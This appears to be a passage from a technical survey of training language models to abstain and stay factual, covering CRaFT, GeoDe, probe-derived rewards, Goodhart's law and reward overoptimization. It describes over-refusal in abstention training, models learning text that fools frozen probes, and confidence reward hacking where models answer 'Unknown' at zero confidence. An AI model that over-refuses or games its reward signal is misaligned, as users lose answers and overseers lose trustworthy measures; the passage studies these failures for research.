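Zhu and colleagues evaluate CRaFT with their own measure, the *Truthful Helpfulness Score* (THS). Let Pc and Pw be the shares of all questions that the trained model answers correctly and wrongly, and let Pc0 and Pw0 be the same shares for the starting model. If each model is a point with these coordinates, the score is the cross product of the two points, divided by its value for a perfect model at (1, 0):

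THS = (Pc · Pw0 − Pw · Pc0) / Pw0 = Pc − Pw · (Pc0 / Pw0)

The starting model scores 0. A model that refuses questions at random also scores 0, because its correct and wrong answers fall in the same proportion. A perfect model scores 1, or 100 if the shares are percentages. The score doesn't depend on old labels for the test questions, unlike the evaluation in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), which sorts test questions by whether the initial model answered them correctly.

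On MMLU, the Llama 3 model started with 66.8 percent correct and 33.1 percent wrong, so each percentage point of wrong answers lowers THS by about 2.02 points. Training on labels based only on correctness gave 63.9 percent correct and 21.6 percent wrong, for a reported THS of 20.4. CRaFT gave 53.3 percent correct and 9.6 percent wrong, for a THS of 34.0. The refusal rate was 14.5 percent with correctness-only labels and 37.1 percent with CRaFT.

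This result suggests more over-refusal, not less. Compared with the simpler labels, CRaFT reduced wrong answers by 12.0 points, but it also reduced correct answers by 10.6 points. Measured by the net change, about 53 percent of the additional refusals therefore replaced errors. Only 25 percent of the answers that the simpler method allowed were wrong, so the additional refusals replaced errors much more often than random refusals would have.

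THS can rise even when over-refusal increases. Suppose a model refuses another 10 percent of the questions, half of which it would have answered correctly. It loses 5 percentage points of correct answers, but with the MMLU starting values its THS rises by about 5. Additional refusals raise THS whenever the error rate on the newly refused questions exceeds the starting model's error rate, here about 33 percent. A fair test of over-refusal would compare the two methods at the same refusal rate. It would also measure *forced-answer accuracy*, a model's accuracy when it must answer every question, to check whether training had damaged its knowledge.

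Zhu and colleagues also tested certainty and rehearsal separately. The table gives the THS for each combination, with the percentage of correct answers in parentheses.

| Model and test set | Correctness only | Certainty added | Rehearsal added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 11.3 (44.5) | 13.0 (39.7) | 11.5 (38.4) | 12.5 (43.9) |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 19.7 (41.3) | 21.1 (45.2) | 20.1 (38.5) | 23.3 (38.5) |
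| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 20.4 (63.9) | 27.2 (57.5) | 25.0 (62.1) | 34.0 (53.3) |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 18.8 (45.4) | 12.8 (49.1) | 20.5 (43.0) | 21.5 (43.5) |

If stale refusal targets were a major cause of over-refusal, removing the improving questions should increase the number of correct answers. Across the table's eight comparisons, four with certainty and four without, adding rehearsal lowered the share of correct answers in seven but raised THS in seven. Rehearsal may help by providing a cleaner set of refusal examples, which teaches the model to refuse more errors.

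The size of the benefit is also uncertain. For Llama 3 on MMLU, adding rehearsal to certainty raised THS by 6.8 points with 1,000 rehearsal questions but by only 0.5 with 200. The main result uses the best of the four rehearsal amounts tested.

*GRAIT* reran the TriviaQA comparison with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For Llama 3, CRaFT's THS fell from 21.5 to 2.0, and its refusal rate fell from 45.6 to 14.5 percent. The THS for correctness-only labels fell from 18.8 to −0.5, so CRaFT still led by about 2.5 points. This lead gives some support to CRaFT's selection of examples, but the training method affected THS much more than the selection did.

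Cheng and colleagues provide further evidence that stale labels are only part of the problem. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on half of their data, sampled its answers to the other half, and applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one reply over another. The resulting model answered 39.30 percent of the test set correctly, compared with 28.57 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the full data. The known and unknown labels still came from the starting model, so a developer can recover many correct answers without relabeling. However, appropriate refusals fell from 46.19 to 38.59 percent.

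### When known questions become unknown

A question labeled known can also become unknown during training. Gekhman and colleagues found that teaching a model unknown facts damaged its recall of known ones. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, so training that stopped after 5 to 10 passes over the data did little harm. After 50 passes, a model trained only on unknown facts answered 55.8 percent of the best-known test questions correctly, down from 95.6 percent at the earlier stopping point. A model trained on partly known facts declined only slightly, from 98.4 to 97.5 percent.

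Across datasets with different mixtures, test accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts learned. In a linear fit, it fell by about 0.8 points for every tenth of the dataset made up of such facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites studies that found a similar increase in false statements in long-form writing and with ordinary instruction data.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the main result in newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts that the models had consistently known. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93 percent, then fell to 78 percent as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known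 facts, accuracy ended at 95.8 percent, so most of the forgetting came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The two studies explain the damage differently. Gekhman and colleagues found that it extended to types of question absent from the training data, and suggested that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Kaplan and colleagues tested this explanation by teaching a model invented facts about which countries places are in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. After 10,000 facts, recall of real places had fallen by 10.3 points with realistic names and 2.1 points with identifiers. With a million facts, the loss was 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for identifiers. A general habit of guessing should have formed in both cases, so the difference suggests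 that new facts interfere mainly with stored facts about similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

If interference is the main cause, "known" labels should go out of date much sooner for questions similar to the newly taught facts. A developer who teaches a model facts about small Italian towns should therefore remeasure questions about other Italian towns first. When a model loses an answer, Kaplan and colleagues note, the training may have damaged recall while leaving the knowledge in the model. A label based on sampled answers can't distinguish damaged recall from lost knowledge.

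Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting with a KL penalty, using a copy of the model saved after one pass of training on known facts as the reference. Accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. In the experiment with invented places, the same penalty also limited the change in hidden states. The average cosine distance between the hidden states of real places before and after training stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.11 without the penalty. Penalizing changes in the weights worked much less well. When the model didn't need to learn new facts, training only the attention weights kept accuracy at 93.1 percent, and the model learned about 1 percent of the new facts.

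Abstention training carries less of this risk when the target for unknown questions is "I don't know", because the data then contains few unfamiliar facts to learn. But the main version of R-Tuning keeps the reference answer in the target, which trains the model on the unfamiliar fact as well as the expression of doubt. Long training on these targets could therefore make the labels of other, known questions out of date.

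Gekhman and colleagues tested the safer version on a dataset in which half the questions were unknown to the model. With the original answers as targets, test accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at the early stopping point to 38.8 percent at the end of training. When they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8 percent, but the share it answered fell from 58.7 to 55.6 percent. Correct answers therefore fell from about 36.3 to 34.4 percent of all questions. That decline was about half as large as with the original answers, but the model gave fewer correct answers at both points.

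Later training can also undo abstention. *SEAT* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on invented facts, a model often answered confidently where it had previously abstained. In plots of its hidden states, familiar and unknown facts formed separate groups before the fine-tuning but overlapped afterward. This overlap is weak evidence that the information is gone, since newly trained probes in the earlier HotpotQA experiment could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The order of training stages can also change what a model answers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. Correct answers were preserved when the knowledge refusals were taught first, but fell substantially when the safety refusals came first.

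## Can the signal be read once, from a frozen copy of the model?

The simplest way to keep a signal from changing during training is to compute it from a *frozen copy* of the starting model, which the developer never trains. The same text always produces the same hidden states in the copy, so a probe fitted on the starting model still fits. The developer can read the signal once, before training, and use it to label or select examples. Alternatively, the developer can pass each new answer through the copy during reinforcement learning and use the probe's score as the reward.

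### What a frozen copy protects

For a text T, the probe on the frozen copy computes

s(T) = σ(w·h₀(T) + b)

where h₀(T) is the hidden state that the starting model produces for T. The current model's weights don't appear in this formula. Training can change how often the model writes T, but not the score of T. The model therefore can't raise the score of "Sydney" by rearranging its own hidden states, which is possible when a developer puts a frozen probe on the model in training into the loss. It can only raise its average score by writing different text. The new text may be more accurate, or it may be unlike anything the developer fitted the probe on, so that the probe scores it wrongly.

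The meaning of the score depends on whether T contains an answer. If T is a question followed by "Canberra", the probe estimates a label for that answer. If T is the question alone, the probe estimates whether the starting model could answer it. That estimate stays the same as the model in training improves, so freezing the copy does not prevent stale labels.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows what can happen with a frozen probe but no frozen copy of the model. The study fitted a probe on a base model to separate problems with a derivable answer from problems without one. It then applied the unchanged probe to the hidden states of models after reinforcement learning, which rewarded verifiable answers and not the probe's score. In six runs where the model's honesty collapsed, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.895 and 0.953. In ten other collapsed runs, however, the scores had shifted so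 that problems without a derivable answer averaged between +2 and +13, and the rest between +22 and +27. A positive score was supposed to mean "derivable", so the original cutoff at zero no longer separated the two groups, whereas a frozen copy would have given each problem its original score.

### Labeling questions before training

GeoDe, the method in *Purging the Gray Zone*, reads the signal once. The developer has the starting model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions, grades the answers, and fits a logistic probe on the hidden state at the last token of each question. The probe then scores the other 78,000 or so training questions. For each one, the developer calculates the signed distance from the probe's boundary:

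d = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖

The developer keeps the 25 percent of questions with the largest distances in either direction. The training target is the reference answer if d is positive and "I don't know" if d is negative. The developer then runs one round of fine-tuning, with three passes over the data.

Because ‖w‖ is the same for every question, GeoDe's distance filter selects the questions with the most extreme probe outputs. If ‖w‖ is 2, a question with w·h + b = 4 has a distance of 2 and a probe output of 0.98, and a question with w·h + b = −4 has a distance of −2 and an output of 0.02. GeoDe would keep both before a question with an output of 0.6. The study uses the filter because the probe is unreliable near its boundary, where its AUROC falls below 0.6. The filter might also reduce the number of stale labels, since borderline questions are the most likely to change status during training,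 but the study doesn't test this.

The study compares GeoDe with the refusal variant of R-Tuning and with *Probe-Tuning*, which labels each question by which side of the probe's boundary it falls on and discards none. The main measure, reliability F1, is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for correctly answering known questions and one for refusing unknown ones. A question is "known" if the initial model answered it correctly. All the methods use only TriviaQA for training, so the other three test sets measure transfer.

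| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Probe-Tuning | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, Probe-Tuning | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

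Replacing graded answers with probe labels didn't help consistently. Probe-Tuning beat R-Tuning in four of the eight comparisons, lost in three and tied in one. The filter helped in all eight, by 0.7 to 8.1 points.

Much of that benefit may not require hidden states. For Qwen3, the study also tested a stricter version of R-Tuning that sampled ten answers per question and kept only questions whose answers were all correct or all wrong. It scored 76.2 on TriviaQA, achieving nearly half of GeoDe's gain over ordinary R-Tuning. A version of GeoDe that reads the hidden state after the model's answer instead of before it scored slightly lower, at 75.6.

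GeoDe's lead also depends on how much data the developer keeps. With Qwen3 on TriviaQA, it scored 73.4 when keeping 12.5 percent of the questions, 77.6 at the chosen 25 percent, and 75.6 at 50 percent. The study compares these settings on the same test sets as its main results, so the best score is probably a little higher than it would be on new questions.

A method can get a higher reliability score even when it gives far fewer correct answers. When the study supplied passages containing the answer, GeoDe answered 51.5 percent of questions correctly and 9.2 percent wrongly, while Probe-Tuning answered 67.3 percent correctly and 13.0 percent wrongly. GeoDe therefore lost about four correct answers for each error it avoided, which is only slightly better than refusing at random, which would have lost five. Its reliability score was still 0.8 points higher than Probe-Tuning's. In the same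 setting, the version of GeoDe that reads the hidden state after the answer gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the matching version of Probe-Tuning.

The study does not report testing the probe again after fine-tuning. Its results show that the starting model's hidden states can supply useful training labels, but they do not show whether the trained model's hidden states still separate known from unknown questions.

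### Filtering a model's own claims

A probe can also select which of a model's own claims to train on. Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, had three models with about seven billion parameters write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They split each text into single claims, ran each claim through the original model, and used a linear probe on a middle layer to predict whether it was true. They deleted the claims that the probe rejected, used another model to merge the rest into a paragraph, and fine-tuned the original model on the result. If the probe rejected every claim, the training target was a refusal.

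The probe's own labels came from MiniCheck, a small model that judges whether a document supports a claim. For biographies, Newman and colleagues used it to check claims about 250 people against their Wikipedia articles. None of these people appeared in the training or test data. Some of these answer-level labels are wrong. In a separate check, MiniCheck agreed with human judgments on 83.1 percent of biography claims.

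The table gives the results for Mistral 7B on biographies. The claim counts exclude refusals.

| Fine-tuning data | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's text, filtered with Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's text, filtered with the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

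About half of the improvement came without any selection for truth. Training on randomly kept claims raised factuality by 23.8 points, compared with 47.0 for the probe filter, mainly because the model learned to write less. The untrained model produced roughly 19 supported claims per answer, and the model trained on probe-filtered text produced about 8.

The probe filter still beat the Wikipedia filter in all nine comparisons, across three models and three subjects, by 0.1 to 7.9 points. Different abstention rates might explain part of the largest gain, on medical terms, where Mistral abstained 18.3 percent of the time with the probe filter and 3.3 percent with the Wikipedia filter. They can't explain Mistral's biography result, because its abstention rates were similar with both filters.

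The probe-filtered training data was less accurate than the Wikipedia-filtered data. For the Mistral biographies, the Wikipedia articles supported only 85.6 percent of the claims the probe kept. Newman and colleagues conclude that training a model on claims it internally represents as true improves its factuality more than training it on claims that are merely true.

A simpler explanation is that the probe favored vague claims, which are easier to support. The claims it kept were shorter, averaging 5.8 words against 7.0. For example, only the probe accepted the claim that the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer died, and only the Wikipedia filter accepted the claim that he became a professor at Halle. On TriviaQA, where an answer is a single fact and vagueness helps little, the probe filter had no advantage. Mistral's factuality was 71.0 percent with the probe filter and 72.9 percent with the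 external one, and Llama 2's was 64.8 and 65.8 percent. TriviaQA is also the test closest to ordinary abstention training.

Newman and colleagues evaluated the text that the fine-tuned models generated but don't report testing the probes on those models. The probes could fail even before fine-tuning. On Wikipedia biographies, the probe for Llama 2 rejected every claim, which left nothing to train on.

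### Rewards from a frozen copy

Reinforcement learning is a harder test for a frozen reader, because the model keeps producing new text and training favors whatever scores well. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to correct or withdraw false claims in its own long answers. They fitted four probes on the starting model, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that checked the claims with web search.

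Each training step starts with the current model writing long answers to factual questions. The frozen copy processes these answers. One probe locates individual claims, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the current model responds to the claim in a separate context, where it must maintain, correct or retract it. The model writes 32 such responses to each flagged claim for the algorithm to compare. The frozen copy processes the responses, and a correction probe or a retraction probe predicts whether Gemini would judge each one successful.

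A correction earns the probability from its probe, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. For a retraction, the algorithm subtracts an adjustable penalty from the probability, applies the same limits and multiplies by 0.65. With a probability of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.1, a retraction earns 0.455 and a correction earns 0.8. Retractions earn less because retracting is easier than correcting, and the penalty adjusts to keep retractions near 40 percent. The algorithm also uses the frozen copy as a judge, through ordinary prompts. Illegible responses earn −0.2, and vague ones earn 0. The reward also includes a KL penalty.

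After 360 steps, the full system had 58 percent fewer hallucinated claims than the original model. This figure combines three effects:

- The trained model made 10 percent fewer false claims without help, about 15.8 per answer instead of 17.5.
- Inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which contributed 35 percentage points.
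- The corrections and retractions themselves contributed 13 points.

The full system also used the probes after training, to find false claims and choose the best of 32 responses to each. The untrained model already achieved a reduction of about 31 percent with the same claim detection and inserted corrections. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 before training, so its improvement didn't come from making fewer claims.

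Prasad and colleagues ran the probe for false claims again after training, using the trained model's own hidden states. At the 0.7 threshold, it caught about 61 percent of false claims, and 88 percent of the claims it flagged were false. The same figures for the starting model, calculated from the published counts, were about 62 and 90 percent, so the probe worked almost as well after training. However, the reward didn't directly depend on this probe's score, so training put less pressure on it than on the correction and retraction probes.

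For those two, Prasad and colleagues tested whether the trained model's hidden states or the frozen copy's worked better for choosing the best of 32 responses. The success rates differed by less than one percentage point. This suggests that the two sets of hidden states rank responses similarly, but both rankings could be wrong in the same way. Gemini also judged the responses to be better, which is stronger evidence against wholesale evasion. With a single response per flagged claim, the share of false claims that the model fixed or properly retracted rose from 17 to 52 percent. However, Gemini had also labeled the probes' training data, so this check could miss errors that Gemini makes consistently.

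The reward probes became less useful for selecting responses after training. Choosing the best of 32 responses raised the success rate from 17 to 31 percent for the starting model, but only from 52 to 55 percent for the trained one. Part of the change comes from the selection rule, which first takes a majority vote between correcting and retracting. Selection still raised the share of claims the trained model fixed from 16.5 to 22.9 percent, while the share it properly retracted fell. The trained model's responses may have become too similar for selection to matter much, or the probes may have become worse at ranking them. The published results don't distinguish between the two.

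Training made the model worse at handling true claims that the system had flagged by mistake, about one per answer. The starting model left these claims alone in 29 to 43 percent of cases, but by the end of training it almost never did. The published reward rules give a positive reward for correcting or retracting a claim but none for maintaining it. The reward probes couldn't compensate, because their training examples covered only responses to false claims and included none of a model wrongly withdrawing a true one. The 58 percent figure includes these changes as new errors, but a developer who monitored only the reward would have missed them.

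Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy and the checks on text quality with preventing evasion. None of their main experiments took the reward from the hidden states of the model being trained, so the experiments don't show how much the frozen copy contributed. The researchers also acknowledge that with further optimization, evasion could become easier than learning the intended behavior.

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses the same arrangement to discourage performative reasoning, steps a model writes for show. Its probe had AUROCs of 0.924 to 0.991 across four kinds of task, but these were measured on text from the base model. The study also calculates the rate of performative reasoning from the frozen probe that supplies the reward, so a fall in that rate could mean either that the reasoning had improved or that the model had learned to write text with lower probe scores.

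### Reading with a different model

The frozen reader can be a different model from the one in training. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used an *observer* model to detect answers that the supplied documents don't support. The observer processes the documents, the question and the finished answer, but generates nothing. A linear probe reads the average of the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens. Rathmayr and colleagues fitted the probe on 15,090 human-annotated answers.

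On 2,700 test answers from six models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a three-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Excluding a model's answers from the probe's training data lowered the AUROC on that model by only about 0.02. When Rathmayr and colleagues prompted the observers to judge whether each answer contained unsupported statements, the AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728. The hidden states contained much more usable information than the observers' direct judgments, although the probe also had annotated examples to learn from.

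These results suggest that a frozen reader can work despite ordinary differences in writing style. They don't show how well it would work on text that a model had learned to write for a high score, because the study tested only detection, with no model in training and so no later signal to measure. The task was also easier in one respect than judging answers from memory, because the observer's input included the evidence.

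An observer is better suited to answer-level labels than to model-level ones. Its hidden states can indicate whether an answer is supported, but they don't directly show whether another model could have answered the question. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with borrowed labels shows the harm in confusing the two kinds of label.

A frozen observer can also become miscalibrated because training succeeds. In the test data, 34.9 percent of answers contained unsupported statements. Suppose an observer is calibrated at this rate and gives an answer a 0.5 probability of being unsupported. If training then lowers the overall rate to 10 percent without changing the distribution of scores within the supported and unsupported groups, the correct probability for that answer is about 0.17. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would then reject many supported answers. Rathmayr and colleagues found a related problem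 without any training. For the two models with error rates near 10 percent, the probe's F1 at this threshold was about 0.40, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 across all six models.

The developer must also keep the technical setup fixed. During development, Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran the observer at a different numerical precision from the one used to fit the probe, and the AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16. A developer who compresses the frozen copy to save memory could therefore damage the signal without changing the probe.

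### Would a second round work?

GeoDe and Newman and colleagues' method each fine-tune the model once, and a second round would start from different conditions. With GeoDe, the frozen copy would give every question the same score as before, so reusing it would only repeat training on the old labels. To get new labels, the developer would have to sample the trained model, which now answers many questions with "I don't know". If the grader counted those replies as wrong, a question the model had mistakenly learned to refuse would keep the label "unknown" in every later round. To avoid this, the developer would need to make the model attempt an answer before labeling the question.

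A second round of claim filtering would give the probe new text to score, but only about 10 claims per biography, down from 63 before training. The model also learned from claims that the probe had already accepted, about 14 percent of which had no support in the Wikipedia articles. A frozen probe gives the same claim the same score every time, so it would accept any of these unsupported claims that the model repeated.

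## Why can optimizing a signal separate it from correctness?

Rewarding a model for high probe scores teaches it to repeat any false claims that the probe scores highly. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization that collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. When the goal is correctness and the proxy is an internal signal, this collapse is *decoupling*, meaning that the signal no longer tracks whether answers are right.

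### A signal as correctness plus error

A signal s can be written as the sum of correctness c and an error e:

s = c + e

An answer is really either right or wrong, but the arithmetic is simpler if c is a continuous measure of quality. Suppose c and e are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0. The expected correctness of an answer with signal s is then

E[c|s] = s · Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(e))

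*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same formula for rewards. If correctness and error both have a variance of 1, E[c|s] = s/2 and the correlation between signal and correctness is 0.71, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected correctness of 1.5. If training raises the error variance to 4, E[c|s] = s/5 and the correlation falls to 0.45, so the same score corresponds to an expected correctness of only 0.6.

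A change in writing style could have this effect. Suppose assertive wording adds 3.5 to the signal whether or not the answer is right, and training leads the model to use it in a random half of its answers. The error variance then rises from 1 to about 4. If the model later uses assertive wording in every answer, the error variance returns to 1 and every score is simply 3.5 higher.

### Selecting answers and changing the model

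In *best-of-n* sampling, a developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both variances at 1, the best of 100 answers has an average score of 3.55 and an average correctness of 1.77. Selecting with a perfect signal would give an average correctness of 2.51. Selection therefore raises correctness, but by less than it raises the score. Under these assumptions, more selection never lowers expected correctness.

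Selection also leaves the relation E[c|s] = s/2 unchanged. But among the top-scoring tenth of answers, the correlation between signal and correctness is only 0.38, because these answers' scores vary less. A developer who checked only the selected answers might wrongly conclude that the signal had stopped tracking correctness.

Training can change the signal's error. If it raises the error variance to 4 without improving the answers, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has a higher average score than before (5.61) but a lower average correctness (1.12).

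*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selecting by a signal with a constant error can't systematically lower quality. When the error varies, the outcome depends on the tail of its distribution, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if further optimization becomes useless for the true goal and *strong* if it becomes harmful. Long-tailed errors make the strong form more likely. A probe's output lies between 0 and 1, so its errors can't be extreme, but a reward based on the unbounded quantity w·h + b has no such limit.

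### Four ways for the relation to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law. In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting for a high signal also selects for a high error, as in the best-of-100 example. This occurs with every imperfect signal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the expected correctness for each score. Replacing a score of 3 with 1.5 corrects the overestimate but doesn't find a better answer.

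*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization produces answers unlike those on which the developer established the relation between the signal and correctness. Suppose a developer fits a probe on answers with at most three names or dates, and the more detailed of these answers are more often correct. Training a model to raise the probe's score might then produce a biography with thirty names and dates, most of them invented, that the probe scores very highly.

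In *causal Goodhart*, the signal and correctness are correlated, but raising the signal doesn't raise correctness. A model that knows a fact tends to answer correctly and assertively. Training it to write assertively raises any signal based on assertive wording, but teaches it no facts. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first proposed the four variants, notes that this problem disappears if one only selects among existing samples. Among the answers the model already writes, the assertive ones are still more often right, so a signal can be useful for choosing answers even if it fails as a reward.

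*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another agent with its own goal. For example, someone could publish a false claim about a medicine on thousands of web pages so that a model trained on them repeats the claim with high certainty and agreement. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the incentive itself changes an agent's behavior, such as a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed cobras. Rewarding a model for its probe score could fit this description even if the model learns to raise the score without intending to deceive anyone.

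### How far can optimization go before quality falls?

The best-known measurements come from reward models, which predict how much people will like a response rather than whether it is correct. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters as a "gold" standard in place of human judges. They trained proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of responses. They optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called *overoptimization*.

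Two formulas fitted the gold score R, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

α sets the initial gain, and β determines how soon it turns into a loss. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the peak score. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Because independent, normally distributed errors can't make the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. The gold standard was a model, so the experiment omits any errors in human judgment.

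*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains geometrically why optimizing a proxy reward can eventually lower the true reward. It represents each possible behavior as a point in a bounded region, and the two rewards as directions. If the angle between the directions is less than 90°, moving toward a higher proxy reward at first raises the true reward too. At the edge of the region, raising the proxy reward further requires changing direction to follow the boundary, which may lower the true reward.

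A simplified example has the same structure. Suppose an answer has a fixed length, with a share x of correct facts, a share y of assertive phrases and the rest neutral text. The true reward is x, and the probe's score is x + 2y. Starting from neutral text, the fastest way to raise the score is to add twice as much assertive phrasing as fact. When the neutral text runs out, x is 1/3. The score can then rise only if assertive phrases replace facts, so optimization reduces x to 0. If the score were 2x + y instead, x would be 2/3 when the neutral text ran out, and would then rise to 1 as facts replaced assertive phrases.

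Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated environments such as grids and random decision problems, with no language models. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. An imperfect proxy therefore often causes no fall, and a fall is less likely when the proxy is closer to the true reward.

Later studies of language models also found different outcomes:

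- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results too.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rewards based on lists of grading criteria. In a medical test outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72 percent.
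- *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that the gold score leveled off instead of collapsing, although 41 to 66 percent of the final proxy gain had no matching gold gain.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) is closer to correctness training because it measured whether a model answered legal questions correctly. The proxy reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Answers to 141 examples changed from correct to incorrect and only 4 changed the other way, while responses became longer and contained more citations. The correlation between proxy reward and accuracy stayed near 0 during training, so the experiment mainly shows the danger of optimizing a poor reward. It is weaker evidence that a signal that initially tracks correctness will stop doing so when optimized.

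### When correctness moves to fit the signal

A signal can also match correctness better because the answers have become worse. This can happen when a developer rewards a model for the accuracy of its stated confidence. Under a pure Brier reward, a model that states a confidence c earns −(1 − c)² if its answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and reports 0.7 earns on average

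0.7 · (−0.09) + 0.3 · (−0.49) = −0.21

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is better. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model with a fixed chance of being right does best by reporting that chance. But training can change that chance, and the model can make itself predictable by always being wrong.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking*. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards on mathematics problems and on questions about supplied texts. They removed some of the texts from HotpotQA-Modified, the text dataset in the table below, which made some questions much harder to answer. The table gives the average reward for an honest answer at two levels of ability, calculated from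 the reward formulas, and the accuracy after training. Giving up with a confidence near 0 gets a reward of about 0 under every formula, so a negative value means that the model gets a higher reward for giving up than for answering honestly.

| Reward | Honest answer, 30% chance of being right | Honest answer, 70% chance of being right | Accuracy, DeepMath, easy | Accuracy, HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Accuracy, HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
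|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.70 | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Log only | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | −0.31 | 0.09 | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 0.18 | 0.58 | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.09 | 0.49 | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
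| Brier-log hybrid | 0.05 | 0.34 | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

For a confidence of c, the log reward is ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The hybrid reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Used alone, the log and Brier rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on every dataset. Late in training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

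Adding 1 point to the ordinary Brier reward for a correct answer prevented the collapse, but with a doubled Brier term the model still gave up selectively. Compared with the correctness-only reward, this lowered accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified by about 16 percent in relative terms on easy questions and 54 percent on hard ones. In theory, the doubled Brier term favors giving up whenever the chance of being right is below 0.5.

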